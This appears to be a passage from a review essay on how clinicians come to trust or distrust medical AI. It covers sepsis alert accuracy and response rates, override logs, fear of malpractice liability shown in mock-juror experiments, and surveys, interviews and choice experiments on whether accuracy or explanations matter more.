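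The hospital had little warning of these problems. In 2021, four radiologists tried the tool before the full rollout and informally reported good experiences. Chance is unlikely to explain why their experience differed from that of later users, because anyone who regularly used a tool that marks many false findings would soon notice them. The four may have been more interested in the tool than their colleagues or had more help with it. Naicker and colleagues recommend running new software in "shadow mode" first, on real scans but without using its output in patient care, so that the hospital can find faults before most staff encounter them.

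### Sepsis alerts and how staff respond to them

Sepsis alerts provide better evidence of what staff do, because hospitals record the response to each alert. The best-known system comes from Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, which released its first sepsis model in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model flagged 6,971 patients, of whom only 843 (about 12%) had sepsis, and missed another 1,709 who had it.

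Most of the correct alerts were also of little use, because only 183 of the 843 were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff who followed up every flagged patient would have found one such patient for every 38 they checked.

The second version gives fewer false alarms. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. When thresholds were set so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the second version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, and more than 100 still used the first.

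Staff would not necessarily have the best impression of the model at the hospital where it performed best. It distinguished patients with and without sepsis better at MetroHealth in Cleveland than at any other site, and it flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis there, compared with 12% at Oregon Health & Science University in Portland. But sepsis was more than three times as common among the Portland patients, so 26% of flagged patients there had it, compared with 20% in Cleveland.

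Even these figures overstate how often the model's alerts are correct, because they count each patient once. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found that 14.5% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, but only about 4% of its individual high scores were correct, or one for every 24 false ones. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts about the same patient for several hours. In Wong and colleagues' analysis, silencing them for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false.

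Staff ignore many alerts like these. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) write in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that staff usually respond to 6% to 45% of alerts from such systems, unless a hospital employs dedicated staff to handle them.

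Henry and colleagues describe an exception, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Over two years at five hospitals, it sent 31,591 alerts, and clinicians recorded an assessment of 89% of them, usually within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed. Two of the researchers had a financial interest in TREWS through a licensing agreement between the university and the company Bayesian Health.

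Acting promptly on alerts may have helped patients. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) cites a study in which hospital deaths were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when they didn't. Prompt action may not account for the whole difference, because clinicians more often dismissed alerts about patients whose sepsis was complex or atypical, and such patients may be harder to save.

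None of these figures shows attention declining over time. The 13% covers a single year, and use of TREWS stayed high for two years. To show a decline, a hospital would need to plot its monthly response rate from the day it introduced the system, along with the share of alerts that were right.

### Winning back staff who distrust an alert

The closest example of a hospital regaining its staff's confidence comes from one of the first to use TREWS, a 285-bed community hospital where Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses. TREWS had replaced an older alert that applied fixed rules, such as whether certain measurements were abnormal, and that staff had found unreliable and repetitive. One doctor called it "irritating" because it kept asking for a blood test whenever anyone opened the patient's chart, even after a clinician had recorded that the patient didn't have sepsis.

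All the interviewees preferred TREWS. Few understood how it worked, and some thought it applied fixed thresholds like its predecessor. They said they had learned what to expect by watching how it behaved with different patients, which supports the claim that trust follows visible performance more than explanations. They also trusted it because colleagues and department heads recommended it, and some had read about how the developers tested it.

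One design choice probably made TREWS's performance easier to see. At the clinicians' request, the developers had it wait for a sign of organ damage before sending an alert, so that staff could check the alert against the patient's condition. An earlier alert might have given doctors more time to treat the patient, but they would probably have taken it for a mistake if they could see nothing wrong.

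We can't tell from the change of alert whether better performance alone restored trust, because TREWS was a new system that also came with training, a team that answered questions, and settings that staff could help adjust. The switch to Epic's new model at Wong and colleagues' four sites would be a cleaner test, because nothing else changed about how staff worked. If trust follows performance, staff should have begun to respond to more alerts, but the researchers did not measure responses.

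Staff may also be slow to notice such an improvement. Suppose an update raises the share of correct alerts from 10% to 20%. A nurse who answered 20 alerts from the old version would have found two correct ones on average, and has about a one in five chance of finding two or fewer in the next 20 from the new version. A nurse who ignores most alerts could take months to answer another 20. In Rittenberg and colleagues' laboratory study, trust fell even while an aid was improving, although participants had to look at every recommendation. Hospitals that update a model may therefore need to tell staff how much it has improved.

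### Why an override log doesn't measure trust

Hospitals often judge a system by how many of its alerts staff override or ignore, but even a doctor with perfect judgement would dismiss 98 of the 114 alerts in the example, an override rate of 86%. TREWS clinicians confirmed sepsis in only about a third of all alerts, but this doesn't show that they distrusted the system, because they assessed nearly nine in ten.

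The same response rate can also reflect very different behaviour. Suppose staff respond to 15 of the 114 alerts, or about 13%. If they choose by looking at the patients, they could find as many as 15 of the 16 real cases. If they respond to whichever alerts arrive when they have a free moment, they will find about two.

Clinicians may also dismiss a correct alert that they agree with because they are already treating the patient. Most of the first Epic model's correct alerts were for patients in this situation or close to it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's measured performance fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before staff had ordered a blood culture, which they usually do when they suspect infection. The model had partly learned to detect that clinicians were already worried.

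Staff may not have time to respond to an alert, whether or not they trust it. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, the University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts because nurses reported receiving too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) suggests that the unfamiliar disease may have made the model less accurate. But it also notes that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died, and that even accurate alerts are disruptive when staff are stretched. Many of the alerts may therefore have correctly identified deteriorating patients, on wards that couldn't do any more for them.

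Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts as they become more numerous. It overlaps with distrust, because false alarms contribute to both, but the remedies differ. A more accurate model should help staff who distrust the alerts, while overwhelmed staff might benefit more from fewer alerts or more colleagues. A hospital could try to distinguish the two causes by checking when staff ignore more alerts. Workload is the likelier cause if this happens on busy shifts and returns to normal on quiet ones, and distrust is likelier if it follows a run of false alarms, however busy staff are.

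High acceptance is equally ambiguous. A radiologist who thinks a circled spot is harmless may still recommend a follow-up scan, in case the software is right and the patient sues. The system would log this as accepted advice.

### Fear of being sued

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this fear is reasonable. In an experiment described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The information they received about an AI varied. The table shows the results for the brain bleed.

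| What participants were told | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and how often its all-clear results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI detected the bleed | 73% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research in which participants judged a radiologist's mistake slightly less harshly when the AI had made the same mistake, but much more harshly when the radiologist had contradicted an AI that was right. In the chest case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found a lung cancer that the radiologist missed. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, thinks many people believe that AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". Participants were more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted the AI when they knew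 how often it was wrong. Publishing a system's error rate could therefore make it legally safer for clinicians to reject its advice, whether or not it changes their trust in the system.

How a radiologist uses AI also affects how jurors judge a mistake. *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026) reports an experiment by Bruno and colleagues in which 282 mock jurors considered a case where the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's alert, nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist had read the scan alone first and then again after the alert, 53% thought so. Some of the Brisbane consultants already read scans twice like this, although it takes more time.

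Doctors judge one another in much the same way. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked people to consider a patient with ovarian cancer who had been harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table shows the average ratings from 1,202 members of the US public, by the dose the patient received.

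| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| **Nonstandard** | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Either dose seemed about 0.4 points more reasonable when the AI recommended it. The researchers also asked 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. When the doctor gave the nonstandard dose, the physicians' ratings were about three-quarters of a point higher if the AI had recommended it. For the standard dose, the AI's recommendation made a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

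These experiments, like malpractice cases, involve patients who came to harm. Doctors aren't sued for correctly dismissing a false alarm. Of the 114 alerts in the earlier example, a doctor could safely dismiss 98, but dismissing any of the other 16 could lead to a lawsuit in which the AI's alert was evidence against the doctor. A doctor who cared only about legal risk would investigate all 114, and 98 patients would have unnecessary tests. Grayson Baird, one of Bruno's co-authors, says radiologists already face growing pressure not to disagree with AI.

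It is not clear how much this pressure changes what clinicians do. The mock jurors read short descriptions, without the expert witnesses and cross-examination of a real trial, and there are few court rulings on the question. Fear of lawsuits is common. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than 52% named it as a source of stress. But it doesn't always lead clinicians to follow the AI. In Brisbane, uncertainty about who would be liable for the software's mistakes made staff more determined to rely on their own reading.

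Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors in legal cases, warns that doctors risk negligence claims if they reject good AI advice and may become the obvious target for a lawsuit if they accept bad advice (Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*). On 9 November 2026, the American Medical Association adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect physicians who decline to follow an AI's recommendation (NewsBreak, 2026, *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*). If some states passed such laws and others didn't, researchers could compare override rates before and after, and estimate how much of clinicians' apparent trust in AI comes from fear of being sued.

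## Surveys and interviews: what clinicians say earns their trust

Override logs record what clinicians did with an alert but not why. Researchers have to ask clinicians for their reasons, and the answers depend heavily on how they ask. In questionnaires, clinicians mostly say they need to understand how an AI reaches its conclusions, while in long interviews they more often say a system has to prove itself before they trust it.

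### Questionnaires about explanations

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. In the survey, 79% agreed that understanding an AI's outputs increases trust, and 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important.

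The researchers interpret the 32-point gap as a sign that clinicians' trust depends on transparency and not on an assumption that AI is reliable. But the two statements aren't comparable, because one is about what would raise trust and the other is about whether AI is reliable now. Only 22 of the 57 respondents had used AI in clinical practice. Most of those who didn't agree that it was reliable seem to have chosen the neutral midpoint, which is reasonable for people who haven't seen it work. The survey also didn't include a statement such as "seeing an AI get cases right increases my trust", so it's unclear whether respondents would have endorsed that even more strongly.

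*Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* (Mihut, Pantea and colleagues, 2026) reports a Romanian survey of 287 people about AI in dental care, in which 87.8% said they would not trust a recommendation if they could not verify the reasoning behind it. Only 52.6% of respondents were dental professionals. The rest were legal professionals (25.1%), forensic physicians (7.3%) and other stakeholders, including health administrators and patient representatives (15%). The groups did not differ reliably on this question, so the figure for dental professionals alone is probably similar. But fewer than half of all respondents were familiar with AI-based healthcare devices, so many were judging a kind of product they knew little about.

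Respondents also rated the importance of clear explanations and of clinical testing before use, with a median of 10 out of 10 for both. These ratings can't show which matters more, because respondents did not have to choose between them. The same problem affects an earlier survey cited in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, a study of citizens' juries. In that survey, 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI to unexplainable AI, but the researchers did not ask them to weigh explanations against accuracy, so they had little reason to turn down an explanation.

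Clinicians may care less about how an AI reaches its decisions when they take its accuracy for granted. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study about software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), most clinicians had no particular wish to understand an algorithm's decision as long as it guaranteed high accuracy, a guarantee no manufacturer can give. One said that in practice "I actually want to know less", because staff were already overwhelmed. The Romanian respondents had to imagine an AI whose reasoning they couldn't check, with no information about its accuracy, so the same person could reasonably give both answers.

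Some questions also lead the respondent. In *Primary Care Provider Preferences Regarding Artificial Intelligence in Point-of-Care Cancer Screening*, the researchers told US clinicians that explainability is "an important factor in determining provider trust" and then asked which kind of explanation they preferred. The answers may be a good guide to which kind clinicians like, but they are weak evidence of whether explanations matter to their trust.

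### Trust that a system has to earn

Interviews let clinicians state their own conditions for trusting a system. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals. A senior cardiologist said AI "needs to prove that it works safely in our patients and in our hospital". An infectious disease specialist said that bacteria in Jordan resist different antibiotics from those in the United States, so a system trained on American prescribing could recommend the wrong drug.

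Some clinicians interviewed in Jordan did not expect to judge a tool's performance themselves. A senior oncology nurse said she would trust a tool if the hospital had verified it, because "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm". A second-year emergency doctor found the idea of AI reassuring, "like having a silent supervisor". This doctor might be slower than the cardiologist to recognise an error, and 17 of the 22 interviewees worried about mistakes presented confidently, which less experienced staff may not feel able to question. Some participants had used AI, but others were talking about systems they expected to see in future.

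Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed 18 radiologists, all of whom had used AI. Most ranked accuracy and reliability as the most important influence on their trust. Sixteen said the institution behind a system affected their trust, and 11 wanted evidence such as clinical trials. But one said that even small companies "can earn trust through performance", and two said a developer's reputation might persuade them to try a product but not to keep using it. Most of those who asked for transparency wanted to understand AI about as well as they understand an MRI scanner, well enough to recognise when something has gone wrong.

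Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV clinic staff in South Carolina a prototype that displayed a patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer suppresses the virus. One participant said they would look into the reasons if they disagreed with a high-risk rating. If the AI matched their own impression, they said, "I don't know that I would click to have a better explanation". Another, who described themselves as distrustful of AI, would consider adopting it after using it "in parallel with what I normally do", but also wanted some view of how it worked.

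Clinicians who look at explanations only when they disagree with the AI save time, but they don't examine the mistakes they share with it. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, the dermatologists' first answer was also wrong in about half of the cases where the AI was wrong. A clinician following the HIV clinic participant's rule would not have opened the explanation for many of those cases.

The HIV study also shows that a trust rating may have little to do with performance. Participants gave the statement that the system could be trusted an average rating of 3.81 out of 5, although they had seen three example patients with fixed risk levels and the researchers had told them that these were not real predictions. The ratings can only reflect the screen design, the explanations and what participants already thought about AI.

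The comments most directly about observed errors come from *Is accuracy enough?* (Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 64 staff in Norwegian laboratories that test nerve and brain function. Staff wrote that earlier experience with poorly performing AI had reduced their trust in AI decision support more broadly. In Lee and See's terms, this trust has low specificity, since staff may distrust a new product because of an unrelated product's errors. The researchers don't say how many people made the comment, and some of the bad experiences concerned how hospitals had introduced the systems. Staff don't always generalise in this way. At the hospital where TREWS replaced an alert that staff distrusted, interviewees preferred the new system.

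Explanations played a larger part in Denmark. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, asked psychologists at an online clinic to try a model that estimates which of four treatments suits a patient. The psychologists said that seeing the model's uncertainty, and the answers for and against each prediction, helped them trust it. Because the patient records were synthetic, they could not learn whether a recommendation had turned out well, and could judge the model only by whether its reasoning resembled their own. They trusted it only for low-risk uses, such as screening before an interview, and wanted continuing evaluation data to maintain that trust.

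### Making clinicians choose between accuracy and explanations

A discrete choice experiment avoids the problem of people rating everything as important. Researchers describe two or more hypothetical products that differ in several features, ask people to pick one, and repeat this with different combinations. From the choices, they estimate how much each feature adds to a product's appeal. They usually measure a feature's importance as the difference in appeal between its best and worst versions, divided by the sum of those differences for all features.

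Suppose the most accurate option adds 6 points of appeal over the least accurate, a full explanation adds 2 over none, and the largest time saving adds 4 over the smallest. Accuracy then has 6/12 of the weight, or 50%, and explanations have 17%. If the researchers had offered a narrower range of accuracy, worth only 2 points, accuracy and explanations would have had 25% each. The weights therefore depend on the range of options offered as well as on clinicians' preferences.

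*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies of this kind, seven of which included health professionals. The table shows what participants in those seven valued most and least, using the review's categories. "Effectiveness" mainly means accuracy, and "format" covers how a system presents its output and fits with other software.

| Participants | Valued most | Valued least | Could they choose explanations? |
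|---|---|---|---|
| 91 primary care providers, United States | Effectiveness | Decision uncertainty | Yes |
| 66 radiologists, United States | Effectiveness | Format | Yes, in one of two experiments |
| 82 radiation oncology professionals, Australia | Effectiveness | Format | Yes |
| 362 clinicians, Ghana | Interaction with the AI | Effectiveness | No |
| 109 trauma surgeons, Netherlands | Format | Decision uncertainty | No |
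| 39 medical staff and 318 members of the public, China | Interaction with the AI | Format | No |
| 114 physicians, Germany | Response time | Interaction with the AI | No |

Professionals ranked effectiveness first in all three studies that let them weigh it against explanations. It ranked lower in the others, and the Ghanaian clinicians valued it least. The Dutch surgeons could not rank it first because accuracy was not among the features they were offered. The three studies in the top rows support the claim that performance matters more than explanations, but they included only 239 people, and all three concerned cancer care.

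The Australian study gives an idea of the size of the trade-off. In *Artificial intelligence in radiation therapy treatment planning*, Lewandowska, Street and colleagues (2024) asked participants to choose between systems that outline healthy organs on a scan so that the radiation beam can avoid them. The systems differed in precision (less than, equal to or greater than manual outlining), explanation (none, basic or detailed) and time per patient (from 30 minutes more to 60 minutes less than current methods).

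Participants valued explanations and greater precision but, according to the researchers, valued the largest time saving most. The time trade-offs that Zhang and colleagues extracted from the study suggest that precision mattered more. A system less precise than manual outlining would have had to save an extra 111 minutes per patient to be as attractive as one that matched manual precision. That is more than the 90-minute difference between the slowest and fastest systems on offer, so the figure is partly an extrapolation. Requiring a clinician to approve the result was worth 32 minutes. The 111 and 32 minutes were the highest and lowest values in the study, which would put the value of an explanation between them.

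Participants in this experiment only read descriptions of the systems' precision and explanations. They knew for certain that a system was "less precise", whereas clinicians at work have to infer this from the errors they notice. None of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed checked whether people's choices predicted what they did with a real system.

### What clinicians want explanations for

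Many clinicians want explanations for reasons other than checking a system's accuracy, so they may still want them when a system has a good record. In the Norwegian survey, 70% of staff were concerned about responsibility when something goes wrong, but only 25% were concerned that AI would increase diagnostic errors. In Romania, 74% of respondents would not use AI if legal liability remained unclear, and 77.4% would hold the clinician responsible for an incorrect AI-assisted diagnosis.

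An explanation can help a clinician defend a decision even if it doesn't improve the decision. The Jordanian cardiologist felt exposed to blame whether overruling the AI or following it. A doctor in that position might want written reasons for every recommendation, even from a system that is right 99% of the time. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* also suggests accountability as a reason physicians might value explanations more than the public does.

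Clinicians also want explanations so that they can act on a prediction. Several of the HIV clinic staff already had a good idea which patients were at risk and wanted to know what to do about it. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from having no transport, they would deal with that first. But the prototype's explanations showed which features had influenced the model's prediction, and a feature can predict a bad outcome without causing it. Staff who assume that the most influential feature is the most useful thing to fix may work on something that does little to lower the patient's risk.

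The 14 clinical experts interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an Australian study of critical care, said that trust depended on accuracy, reliability and whether the system's reasoning matched their own. They valued explanations particularly when a situation was complex or new to them. A clinician who has watched a system handle hundreds of routine cases has evidence of how well it handles them, but much less evidence of how it will handle a rare one.

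Inexperience with AI could be another reason for the emphasis on explanations. People who have never seen a system succeed or fail cannot judge its performance, but they can easily imagine wanting an explanation. The radiologists, all of whom had used AI, mentioned accuracy almost twice as often as transparency. But they also differed from the survey respondents in profession and in how researchers questioned them. At Emory, staff who had used AI did not reliably trust it more or less for stable patients than other staff did, although 22 users are too few to rule out a large difference.

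Surveys of patients suggest the opposite. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes surveys in which dermatology patients gave explainability 26.6% of the weight in their choices and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. The gap was wider among patients who had used AI before, at 29.5% and 16%. These patients may not have seen AI make mistakes, and patients can rarely tell whether a diagnosis is right. Still, the results make it harder to assume that experience alone would shift clinicians' attention from explanations to performance.

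### Comparing what clinicians say with what they do

Surveys and interviews are good evidence of what would make clinicians refuse a system, such as unclear liability or a ten-minute wait for each scan. They also record reasons that don't appear in an override log, including the bad experiences with other products that the Norwegian staff described. But what clinicians say they value may not match what they use, as Nagendran and colleagues found for explanations in their eye-tracking study.

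The percentages are also less precise than they look. Darla and colleagues, Mihut and colleagues, and Dunker and colleagues could not calculate a response rate for health professionals, because they didn't know how many had received the invitation. People with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. Only 57 people responded at Emory, so the 95% confidence interval for the 47% who considered AI reliable runs from 35% to 60%, and that range doesn't account for who chose to take part.

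Hospitals could test some of these accounts with little effort. The HIV clinic participant expected to open explanations only after disagreeing with the AI. Software could check this by recording each clinician's own assessment before showing the AI's, then logging whether they open the explanation. Researchers could also ask staff to rank accuracy, explanations and speed before a new tool arrives, and again after they have seen its first few errors. If performance matters as much as the interviews suggest, the staff who notice the most errors should lose the most trust, however highly they ranked explanations at the start.
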